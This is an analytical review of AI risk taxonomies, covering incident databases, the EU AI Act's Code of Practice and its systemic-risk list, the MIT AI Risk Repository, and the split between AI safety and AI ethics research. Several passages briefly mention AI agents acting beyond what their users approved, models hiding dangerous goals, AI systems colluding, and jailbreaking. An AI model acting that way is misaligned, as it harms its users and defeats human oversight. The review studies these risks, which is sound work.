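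Most of the generative AI incidents harmed people who had not used the system, which supports the decision by Bird and colleagues to list affected parties separately from users. However, an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI in general found that most of the harm fell on users.

The counts include some harms that may not have happened. When a report left the outcome unclear, Li and colleagues assumed the worst. For example, a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, and they recorded the case as if the decision had been wrong.

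### Harms that the expert lists miss

Li and colleagues began with the 2023 list by Weidinger and colleagues and the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues. The only new harm among their 41 was AI output flooding places meant for human work. Several magazines, for instance, closed their online submissions because editors couldn't cope with the number of poor AI-written stories. This suggests the older lists were fairly complete, although people who start from a list tend to find what is on it.

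Rowe and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from complaints. They used a language model to search 5.7 million posts in 1,000 Reddit forums, which gave them 575,000 posts about harm from AI. The model then picked out the main ideas and organised them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without being shown an existing taxonomy. (It may well have encountered some in its training data, so the result isn't completely independent.)

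Two researchers compared the Reddit taxonomy with the 24 subcategories in the repository by Slattery and colleagues. It fully covered 13 of them, partly covered eight and missed three. The missing ones included the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems, which are also absent from the two older lists of social and ethical risks, probably for a similar reason. More than 70% of the posts were about harm to the person writing, and people rarely experience the concentration of power as a specific event in their own lives.

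The posts also revealed harms that experts had missed. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over an AI companion that a company had withdrawn or changed. These posts peaked in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, first briefly and then permanently. Rowe and colleagues found no equivalent harm in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. The 2021 entry on over-reliance comes close, but it covers harm from using a chatbot rather than from losing access to one.

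The dataset contains fewer reports of harm than its size suggests. When researchers checked 50 of the posts that the model had accepted, 30% were not about harm from AI. If that is typical, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts should have been excluded. User frustration was the most common label, at 45%, and many of those posts were routine complaints about a product. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

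Companies also overlook some risks. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues asked a language model what could go wrong if AI agents did, or helped with, 2,078 tasks from a US government database of occupations. It produced 8,356 scenarios. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample from their own occupations, with an average score of 4.03 out of 5. The team added 222 real incidents and 11 failures from an experiment, and ended up with 15 categories of risk.

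They then checked whether ten earlier classifications covered those categories, including those by Critch and Russell, Shelby and colleagues, and Slattery and colleagues. Nine fully covered discrimination, but none fully covered operational failures, such as an agent that halts a company's work. Eight didn't mention operational failures.

This comparison favours the newest taxonomy because La Malfa and colleagues judged the others by categories they chose themselves. One of the ten taxonomies is limited to AI that generates speech, so nobody would expect it to cover business operations. The result is still useful to an employer who had planned to rely on a general list.

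The scenarios also don't record actual harm, because one model wrote them in response to one set of instructions. Loss of skills and oversight made up 21% of them, almost always where an agent helped a worker rather than replaced one. That risk is plausible, but the percentage shows only how often the model wrote about it. The model wrote no scenarios about geopolitical and security risks, and all the cases in that category came from real incidents.

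### Why slow harms and catastrophes are missing from the records

Among the 499 incidents, Li and colleagues found one case of job loss, two of environmental harm and six of declining trust in public information. We can infer very little from these counts about how serious those harms are. Both of their databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be sudden. If publishers gradually hire fewer young writers, there is no event to report, and no applicant can prove that AI was the reason. Economists can notice the change in employment statistics, but it will not appear in a database of news stories.

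Li and colleagues also chose not to guess at long-term effects. They recorded a copyright violation only as a copyright violation, even if many such violations might eventually make human art less valuable.

Databases miss many sudden harms as well. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. That is about 350 victims in one survey, whereas Li and colleagues recorded sexualisation in 46 incidents worldwide. An incident can have many victims, but most such cases probably never reach a database. Fraud victims often stay silent out of embarrassment, and employees hide their unauthorised use of AI. Companies often don't have to publish the problems they find in testing, and they have little incentive to.

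Uneven reporting can make the rarer of two harms look more common. Suppose journalists report 50 of 100 deepfakes of politicians and 10 of 10,000 scams against private individuals. A database built from their reports will contain five times as many deepfakes as scams, although scams are 100 times as common.

Socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up 18% of the risks researchers list but 4% of incidents. For the same reason, this gap would probably appear whether or not researchers were right to be this concerned, so it doesn't show that they worry too much. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* treats their concern as forward-looking, because such harms take longer to develop and are harder to trace.

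A database of recorded harms can't contain a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and nobody would be left to record human extinction. A few years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe were 45% every year, the chance of five years without one would be 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Five years without a catastrophe therefore make an annual risk above 45% look unlikely, but they can't distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 0.1% with any confidence. This calculation also assumes that the annual risk is constant, which is doubtful while AI is improving so quickly.

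Smaller accidents can provide some of the missing evidence. The Reddit posts about runaway agents suggest that AI can do damage its user didn't ask for, which is one step in many scenarios about losing control of AI. The posts don't show how likely the later steps are.

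## What does the choice of scope change in law?

In the EU, the label "systemic" can decide whether the developer of a leading AI model has to assess a risk before release. The AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models (the companies that put them on the market) to have a copyright policy and, apart from some open-source developers, to document their models. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have four further duties under Article 55:

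- testing the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it fail
- assessing and reducing systemic risks at EU level
- recording and reporting serious incidents
- protecting the model and its hardware from cyberattacks

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

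### Which models have the extra duties

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in this group, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 12 days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its reach.

Training computation is fairly easy to measure, but it is only a rough indicator of danger. Hacker and colleagues point out that the threshold could exclude a smaller model that runs inside critical infrastructure and include a huge one that hardly anyone uses.

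In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the independent experts who drafted the EU's guidance on these duties say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, but warn that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, or at least to give providers a quick way to contest it.

### How a risk gets onto the list

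The guidance is a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its *Safety and Security Chapter* for models with systemic risk. Following the Code is the standard way to show compliance, but it isn't conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign still has the legal duties.

Appendix 1 of the chapter is in effect a taxonomy of large-scale risk, and a risk can enter a provider's assessment by two routes. One route leaves the decision largely to the provider:

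1. The provider lists risks that its model might pose, drawing on five types, which concern safety, public health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it has to draw on include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, harm to non-humans and concentration of power.
2. It examines the characteristics of each risk. Three are essential and repeat the Act's definition in Article 3(65), including the condition that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Six others count in favour, such as speed, chain reactions and harm that is hard to reverse.
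3. It also looks at possible sources of the risk. The appendix lists 37, including "discriminatory bias" and a tendency to make things up.
4. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

The other route is automatic. Every provider that follows the Code has to treat four risks as systemic:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A model makes attacks or accidents with such materials much easier or more damaging |
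| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | A model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | A model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Once a risk counts as systemic, the provider has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. It must usually bring in independent evaluators and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before release. A provider that decides at step 4 that discrimination isn't systemic does not have to do any of this for discrimination.

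The four automatic risks correspond fairly well to four of the 13 categories in the 2024 taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues: warfare, control, security and, in part, democracy. The taxonomy also has categories for discrimination, the environment, harms to non-humans and power, which the Code lists only as examples. The Code treats "irreversible change", another of the 13 categories, as one of the characteristics that help to identify a systemic risk, which seems a better place for it.

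### How discrimination lost its place

Discrimination was on the automatic list for the first two drafts.

| Version | Automatic risks | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | 6 | On the list, as "large-scale discrimination" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | 5 | On the list, but without deliberate misuse |
| Third draft, March 2025 | 4 | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | 4 | An example that providers have to draw on |

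The European Commission's first draft had a separate entry for using AI to automate AI research. Its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved this into an entry on loss of human oversight, which reduced the number of entries from six to five. The removal of discrimination reduced it from five to four.

Other risks to fundamental rights were never on the automatic list. In the first version, the drafters asked for advice on how to handle sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. In the second version, providers would have committed to considering these images, along with privacy and surveillance. The third version made them optional too. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that providers would have had to define risk tiers, including a level too dangerous to accept, only for the automatic risks.

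The final wording is somewhat firmer because a provider can no longer skip the examples when it draws up its list. However, the provider can still consider discrimination briefly and conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

A survey from the same month as the first draft divided systemic risk quite differently. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how well 27 safety measures would work against four risks taken from the AI Act:

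- disruption of critical sectors, including through cyberattacks
- negative effects on democratic processes
- serious threats to public health or safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones
- harmful bias and discrimination

Only the weapons category closely matches the Code's list. Bias is a category only in the survey, and loss of control appears only among the Code's automatic risks. Both lists are defensible selections from the same law, so the Act leaves a lot of freedom to whoever draws one up.

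The experts thought several measures would help with all four risks. For example, between 62% and 87% of them, depending on the risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. This suggests most of them saw a role for model providers in reducing bias. But the researchers had told them to assume that each measure was compulsory, well executed and competently supervised. Only 25% of the people invited took part, and 7.9% of participants worked in industry.

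### The charge of a fundamental-rights gap

Before discrimination was removed from the list, CDT (2024) objected that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over rights risks already supported by evidence.

The third draft drew a much stronger protest from eight people who had negotiated the Act for the European Parliament and the EU's governments. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Benifei, Artigas and colleagues told the Commission that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention". They accuse the drafters of confusing the question of which models have extra duties with the question of which risks must be assessed. Capabilities help to determine which models have extra duties, they argue, but the provider of such a model must then assess every systemic risk it poses, including those to fundamental rights and democracy.

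CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) adds an argument based on the rest of the Act. Providers of these models must report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It would be odd to require a company to report such a breach but not to look for the danger beforehand.

Article 3(65) is a difficulty for the critics because it applies the word "specific" to the risk and not just to the model. In the critics' favor, Recital 110, one of the Act's explanatory passages, names harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks that models could pose. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but can't override its articles, so neither side's case is conclusive.

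### Three readings of "specific"

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

| Reading | When a risk is specific | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By category | Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk at all | Excludes nearly everything, since older models can also discriminate or help with cyberattacks |
| By level | The risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models | Includes biological weapons if new models help attackers much more; discrimination is disputed |
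| By presence | The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them | Includes discrimination and false output, because all these models generate text |

They would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that the law is best read as defining high-impact capabilities by their level. The Commission's guidelines treat these capabilities as specific to the most advanced models, so being able to write text isn't enough.

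Under the reading by level, a danger that old and new models share equally isn't systemic, however serious it is. Oddly, dangerous older models therefore make it easier to exclude a risk.

It also leaves open whether to compare the risk per question or the total harm. Suppose an old model and a new one both give a biased answer to 1% of questions about salaries. The risk per question is the same, so by that measure bias isn't specific to the new model. But if people ask the new model a hundred times as many questions, it gives a hundred times as many biased answers. Hacker and colleagues rely partly on this wider use when they argue that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk. Someone who thinks "specific" refers to what a model can do, not how widely it is used, would reject the argument.

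There is also some evidence of a difference per question. CDT cites research in which larger models were better at processing African American English but also showed more prejudice against people who use it. This is a risk that grows with capability, but it is only one form of bias, and the wider evidence on model size is mixed.

False output fits the legal definition of systemic risk less well because error rates tend to fall as models improve. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow argument for including it, that an advanced model's mistakes may be more convincing. They find it easier to include environmental damage because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy. Environmental damage that no individual user would notice may therefore fit the definition better than a false accusation against a named person.

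The definition also requires a significant impact on the EU market. Discrimination can meet this condition if biased hiring puts the wrong people in jobs or biased credit scoring keeps people from borrowing. Hacker and colleagues want lawmakers to drop the condition, because a violation of someone's dignity matters even if it has no measurable effect on trade.

### The case for a short list

The drafters' main defence is legal. In their statement, they call the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition and ask the Commission to confirm that providers' duties cover only risks specific to those capabilities. If they are right, a longer automatic list would have gone beyond the law.

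A short list also concentrates effort. The Code's appendix on testing gives at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks and testing methods (reproduced in Zacherl's unofficial online edition, *Code of Practice*, 2025). At that rate, one team testing for each risk in turn would need at least 80 working days for the four automatic risks and at least 260, about a full working year, for all 13 categories in the 2024 taxonomy. Large companies can run several teams at once, but people who know both AI testing and biological weapons are scarce. A supporter writing in AI Frontiers (*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025) expects the chapter to push developers towards "measurably safer practices".

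Measurement is another reason. A developer can test whether its model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent without knowing who its customers are, but whether a biased answer amounts to illegal discrimination depends on who uses it and for what decision.

This argument is weakened by the fact that the drafters had already considered it. When they chose risks for the second draft, they asked whether model providers could meaningfully assess each one and whether anyone had shown how, and they still included large-scale discrimination. They also noted that a provider can sometimes assess a risk that only someone else can reduce, which seems true of many kinds of bias.

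Another reason was to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already had. A group of rights organisations and experts replies in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that only one of these frameworks made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse material. Building on the frameworks adopts the companies' own priorities without showing that those priorities are right.

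Finally, the drafters argued that other laws deal better with the optional risks. They named the Act's own rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection law (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. This is a reasonable way to divide the work if those laws really cover the harms, but CDT finds large holes in them:

- The Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply only to listed "high-risk" uses, and a product built on a powerful model may not be one of them.
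- Data protection law covers personal data, and how it applies to AI models is still partly unsettled.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

### Article 34 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the most interesting comparison, because it also uses the term "systemic risk" but names fundamental rights outright. Its duties on systemic risk apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies have to assess four groups of risks:

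- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children and people's well-being

Article 34 applies to a platform because of its number of users, regardless of how advanced its technology is. It also does not require showing an effect on the EU market. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act does.

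However, naming a right doesn't guarantee a good assessment. CDT cites an early analysis that found the platforms' first reports concentrated on what users post and neglected risks from the design of the platforms' own services, including their algorithms.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both apply when a platform builds a general-purpose model into its service, as X has done with Grok. Recital 118 of the AI Act then presumes that an assessment under the Digital Services Act is enough, unless significant systemic risks appear that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this presumption only if the platform studies how the model and the recommendation system make each other's harms worse.

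### Who has to check a biased chatbot?

Suppose a chatbot that gives career advice tells women to ask for lower salaries than men with the same CV because of a bias in the underlying model. Who has to look for that bias depends on the model and the product.

| Situation | Who has to assess the bias |
|---|---|
| A stand-alone chatbot built on one of the most advanced models | The model's provider has to consider discrimination, but can decide that it isn't systemic |
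| The same model in software that screens job applicants | The software's provider, because recruitment is a high-risk use |
| The same software in a public authority's recruitment | The software's provider, and the authority through a fundamental rights impact assessment |
| The chatbot as part of a very large platform or search engine | The platform or search engine, under Article 34 |
| A stand-alone chatbot built on an older, less capable model | Nobody, under the AI Act's systemic-risk and high-risk rules or Article 34 |

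The screening software's provider only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the software's design or by giving users technical information, so the software may be less well covered than it looks. CDT doubts that this duty would cover a bias inside another company's model. The software company could ask the model's provider for help, but it would have to know what to ask. Under the final Code, a signatory normally has 14 days to supply information that the company needs to understand the model and comply with the Act.

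Most private employers that use the software don't have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, because the duty covers public authorities and only some private organisations.

A product can also move from one row to another. Hacker and colleagues report that the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT Search under the Digital Services Act. Designation would add a duty to assess discrimination, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

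The woman who uses the older chatbot may get the same bad advice as the others. If an employer then paid her less than a man for the same work, EU equality law could help her, but only after she had lost the money and found out why.

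## Should one taxonomy cover harms at every scale?

Researchers have already built lists of AI risks that range from insults to pandemics. The largest is the MIT AI Risk Repository, by Slattery and colleagues. Its first version, from August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 taxonomies and similar frameworks, according to the project's *Repository Update* (2025). The March 2026 version has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

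Even this list leaves out frameworks that deal with only one kind of risk, one sector or one very specific tool. The team gave the image generator DALL-E as an example of such a tool, so this exclusion is probably why the list by Bird and colleagues isn't among the 74.

### How the 2022 list had to change

Slattery and colleagues used a method called best-fit framework synthesis. Researchers take an existing taxonomy, sort new items into it, note what doesn't fit, and change the categories until nearly everything does. The team started from the 2022 version of the language-model list by Weidinger and colleagues, which was widely cited, covered many kinds of risk and belonged to a series that its authors kept updating. One researcher did the sorting in three rounds and discussed the results with the others:

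1. Among the first 100 risks, the most common misfits concerned AI systems that fail or that attackers can exploit. The team added a seventh category for capability and safety. It also added entries for attacks on AI systems, handing essential decisions to AI, races between developers, weak governance, and the loss of a shared sense of reality.
2. After another 100 risks, the team reworded entries that applied only to language models. It expanded the entry on unfair distribution of AI's benefits to include the concentration of power. It also justified placing the welfare of AI systems under safety, on the grounds that safety could include protecting AI from people.
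3. After the remaining 577 risks, the team separated AI that pursues its own goals from AI that has dangerous capabilities.

This produced 23 entries, or "subdomains". The team apparently added the 24th, on harm from interactions between AI systems, in a later update.

By the team's own coding, the 2022 list covers 13 of the 24. Some of the 11 additions are large-scale by nature, such as races between developers and failures of governance. Others can harm a single patient, such as a system that breaks down in unfamiliar conditions or makes decisions nobody can explain. So scale accounts for only part of what the 2022 list lacked.

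Under the same coding, the large-scale taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues covers 18 subdomains, more than the 2022 list does, even though it only includes harms above a minimum size. The six it lacks are toxic content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, false information, fraud, and the devaluation of human work. The 2022 list covers all six, so the two lists together cover all 24 subdomains and overlap on only seven.

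This neat fit is partly due to how the repository was made. The repository started from the 2022 list, Risto Uuk is one of its authors, and Slattery helped write the large-scale taxonomy. The coding also seems to count both Uuk and colleagues' 13 categories and the sources of risk they list, such as over-reliance. Still, nobody designed the two lists to complement each other, and a reader who consulted only one would miss a lot. Most frameworks are narrower than either. Frameworks cover eight of the 24 subdomains on average, and none covers them all.

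### Seven domains, sorted again by cause

| Domain | What it includes | Share of frameworks | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment, toxic content, worse performance for some groups | 70% | 14% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked or inferred information, attacks on AI systems | 67% | 13% |
| Misinformation | False output, loss of a shared reality | 47% | 5% |
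| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, fraud | 73% | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | Over-reliance, loss of human autonomy | 52% | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power, inequality, devalued work, races, weak governance, environmental damage | 77% | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Conflicting goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, opacity, AI welfare, interacting systems | 78% | 26% |

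These percentages measure how much attention each subject gets, not how dangerous it is. A framework counts as covering a domain if it includes just one matching risk, so a domain with six subdomains is more likely to be counted than one with two. The 74 frameworks also include three successive lists by Weidinger and colleagues, which gives that team's choices extra weight.

The figures for subdomains are more informative. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of frameworks, and AI that pursues its own goals appears in 49%, so neither is a niche concern. Governance failure appears in 27%, interactions between AI systems in 7% and AI welfare in 3%.

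Slattery and colleagues made a separate classification by cause because some frameworks list outcomes, others list how or when a danger arises, and neither kind fits well into the other. They adapted it from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. AI systems cause 42% of the risks and people cause 38%. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%. Most risks (62%) arise after deployment, and 13% arise before it. For the remaining risks in each breakdown, the source was unclear or supported more than one classification.

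The causes of risk differ between subjects. The team coded 77% of the risks of fraud and manipulation as intentional acts by people, and 64% of the risks of unfair discrimination as unintentional acts by AI. The team suggests that regulators could address human decisions through training requirements and AI actions through technical standards. This division could be misleading for discrimination, because people choose the training data and decide where to use the model. The coding follows how each framework describes a risk, and that description may not be the best guide to who can prevent it.

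The repository doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks interact, which is its main weakness for anyone interested in scale. For example, its entry on toxic content includes both profanity and child sexual abuse material. The team couldn't code some very large harms, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", because the descriptions were too broad. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody outside the team has tested whether other people would sort the risks the same way.

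### Two official lists that mix scales

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, has a much shorter taxonomy, which divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In its July 2024 generative AI profile, NIST lists twelve risks alphabetically, but it suggests in a footnote regrouping them in much the same way, based partly on an early version of the international report.

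| Group | International report, 2026 | NIST's twelve risks, regrouped |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Criminal use of AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | Weapons information; weaker information security; unreliable public information; abusive images; over-reliance and emotional entanglement; loss of privacy |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control | Confident falsehoods; dangerous or hateful content; bias and uniformity; untraceable components; loss of privacy |
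| Systemic | Effects on the labour market; risks to human autonomy | Environmental damage; intellectual property; loss of privacy |

None of these groups is defined by scale. Misuse, for example, includes both a fake intimate image of one woman and a biological attack. NIST places privacy in all three groups. This is reasonable because a model can leak data by accident, a thief can extract it, and an economy can come to depend on collecting it. Over-reliance seems to fit less well under misuse, because a user can trust a chatbot too much without anyone intending harm.

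The two lists leave out different things. NIST's twelve risks do not include loss of control or damage to the labour market, though NIST mentions labour markets as an example of harm that extends beyond a single system or organisation. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed. They limited the new edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel on AI.

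That limit concerns capability rather than scale, and it doesn't fit everything on the list, since image generators could already produce fake intimate images in 2023.

NIST covered risks with an existing evidence base and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. But its entry on weapons is mostly about what AI may do in the future, and cites studies in which language models gave little more help with biological attacks than a search engine. Including weapons was probably wise, given the precautions several developers took in 2025. Strictly requiring evidence would have excluded the risk until it was more pressing.

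Politics can also change an official list. In July 2025 the White House, in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general AI risk framework, which NIST is revising. The instruction doesn't name NIST's generative AI profile, but three of the profile's twelve entries deal with closely related subjects. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the profile in 2026.

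### How little the two fields discuss each other

A combined list would have to bring together risks from both AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers from the two fields. They found 60 detailed risk categories in the ethics papers, including biased automated decisions and emotional over-reliance, and 56 in the safety papers, including jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and models that flatter their users.

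They highlight seven areas of overlap:

- systems that nobody can interpret or explain
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- lack of openness about training data
- poor performance when conditions change
- malicious use

Ethics and safety researchers often have different goals under the same heading. Ethics researchers may ask whether someone who was refused a loan gets an explanation they can act on. Safety researchers more often want to see inside a model so that they can monitor and control it. An explanation that satisfies one group may be useless to the other.

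To measure how far the fields engage with each other, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. One was how directly the paper addressed the other field, and the other was how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They treated scores below 3 as low, which gave four groups:

| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
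| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The researchers also scored 272 of the papers by hand and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers revised some of their scores in light of the model's reasons, so the later figures are not an independent check on the model.

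The check was also uneven, covering all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three small groups but only 100 of the roughly 3,360 that it had called disengaged. Even if all 100 were correct, the error rate among the rest could be as high as about 3%, by a standard rule of thumb. That could mean about 100 overlooked papers, which would lower the share of disengaged papers from 95.4% to about 92.5% but wouldn't change the broad finding.

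A bigger problem is that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't distinguish papers that refuse to discuss them from papers to which they are irrelevant. A paper about how a robot learns to walk, for example, has little reason to discuss racial bias. The figure is therefore good evidence that the fields rarely discuss each other, but not that they are hostile.

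The collection has other limits. Its safety papers came partly from 35 selected laboratories and researchers, and it excludes online forums, where much of that field's discussion takes place. It also leaves out "sociotechnical" safety research, which combines social science with AI safety and would probably show more engagement.

### The case for separate lists

Supporters of separate lists can argue that the evidence available depends on the scale of the harm. An auditor can count how often a hiring tool rejects qualified women, but human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to count. A combined list with a strict standard of evidence would leave out most catastrophes, while one with a loose standard would be less useful to an auditor.

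Specialisation also has advantages. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh support more cooperation, but they accept that working apart lets researchers avoid divisive arguments about values and focus on concrete progress. Working apart also preserves different ways of thinking, which a forced compromise might dilute.

Another concern is that attention to one kind of harm will crowd out attention to the other. Suppose one AI risk kills 1,000 people every year, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100 million. The second causes 100,000 expected deaths a year, yet each risk gets one line on a list. Someone worried about catastrophe could reasonably fear that a company would address the familiar risk, treat that as sufficient, and neglect the one that matters more.

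Ranking the list by expected deaths would create the opposite problem. Even a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 80,000 expected deaths a year, far more than the 1,000 deaths that are certain. A harm that humiliates people without killing them would never reach the top. The ranking also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of the 100-million-death catastrophe were one in a million, its expected toll would be 100 a year, and it would rank below the 1,000 certain deaths.

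Separate lists also protect against interference. If all agencies relied on a single official list, one government could remove a subject for every agency at once.

This approach depends on somebody writing the other list and acting on it. Bengio and colleagues could drop bias from their report with little loss if the UN panel covers it well. But the EU's Code of Practice left discrimination largely to other laws, and critics found large gaps in those laws.

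### The case for one list

The main argument for a combined list is that small and large harms can have the same cause. If nobody understands how a model reaches its decisions, a rejected applicant can't prove discrimination, and a safety team can't tell whether the model is hiding a dangerous goal. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) similarly compares ethicists' demand for transparency with safety researchers' attempts to interpret models. It also pairs accountability with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems whose work is too complex for people to check easily.

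Harms can also grow. A biased hiring tool may affect one applicant this year and a whole labour market later. According to the theory of accumulative risk, enough ordinary harms could eventually contribute to a catastrophe. If one agency tracks small harms and another tracks large ones, a harm may grow out of the first agency's remit and into the second's without anyone noticing.

Two teams working from different lists may also undermine each other's safeguards. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that a filter for toxic language can discriminate against some dialects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give another example, a proof that it is harder for a model to learn to be both robust and private than to be either alone. A company that assigns robustness to its safety team and privacy to its ethics team may discover this conflict late.

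Some risks don't belong clearly to either AI safety or AI ethics. Two AI systems may each be safe alone but collude or fail together, for example because they share a component. Safety researchers worry about the collusion and ethics researchers about the shared component. But of the 163 papers that engaged with or drew on the other field's ideas, only six dealt with such risks.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that AI safety is best understood without a sharp division between catastrophic and other harms. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) gives practical reasons for the same view. If people equate AI safety with preventing extinction, researchers with other motives may feel excluded, the public may overlook more ordinary dangers, and people who doubt the extinction forecasts may oppose useful safety measures. Its review of mostly peer-reviewed research found much work on immediate problems,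 such as making current systems harder to fool.

But someone could agree that safety includes every harm and still want a separate team for biological weapons. A shared taxonomy doesn't guarantee shared research, either. None of the 59 papers that truly combined the two fields addressed robustness against attacks, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers. So far, the fields have interacted mostly on which values AI should serve and who should govern it, and much less on engineering.

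### Does talk of extinction obscure present harm?

Critics of AI safety often argue that focusing on unlikely catastrophes takes limited time, money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised groups. *Mind the Gap!* calls this the "Distraction Argument". It pairs this with a "Scoping Argument" against AI ethics, in which critics question whether the field's recommendations are practical. The paper leaves both disputes open.

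Some critics also argue that fears of losing control of AI assume it works better than it does. This objection is weaker now that AI agents take consequential actions their users never approved.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests each premise of the distraction charge and finds the charge largely unsupported. It argues that even if politicians do concentrate on future AI, talk of existential risk may not be the reason. The UK's 2023 summit emphasised existential risk, but international meetings tend to choose global problems, much as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution. Internet searches also suggested that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady, and organisations working on it were still receiving funding.

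This is a good reply to the claim that existential risk has driven out concern for present harm. It is weaker against the claim that present harms would have received more attention without the focus on existential risk, because steady funding doesn't show what funding would have been in that case. Both subjects could also gain attention and still compete for regulators' limited time.

Later events give the critics some better examples. The international report dropped bias, and the EU's Code made it optional to consider discrimination, while both documents kept possible catastrophes. However, the people responsible attributed these changes to the work of other bodies and the wording of the law, and neither case shows that money or staff moved. The US instruction to NIST also targeted present-day concerns, but the White House justified it on grounds of free speech and objectivity, not extinction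 risk.

### One catalogue with several shortlists

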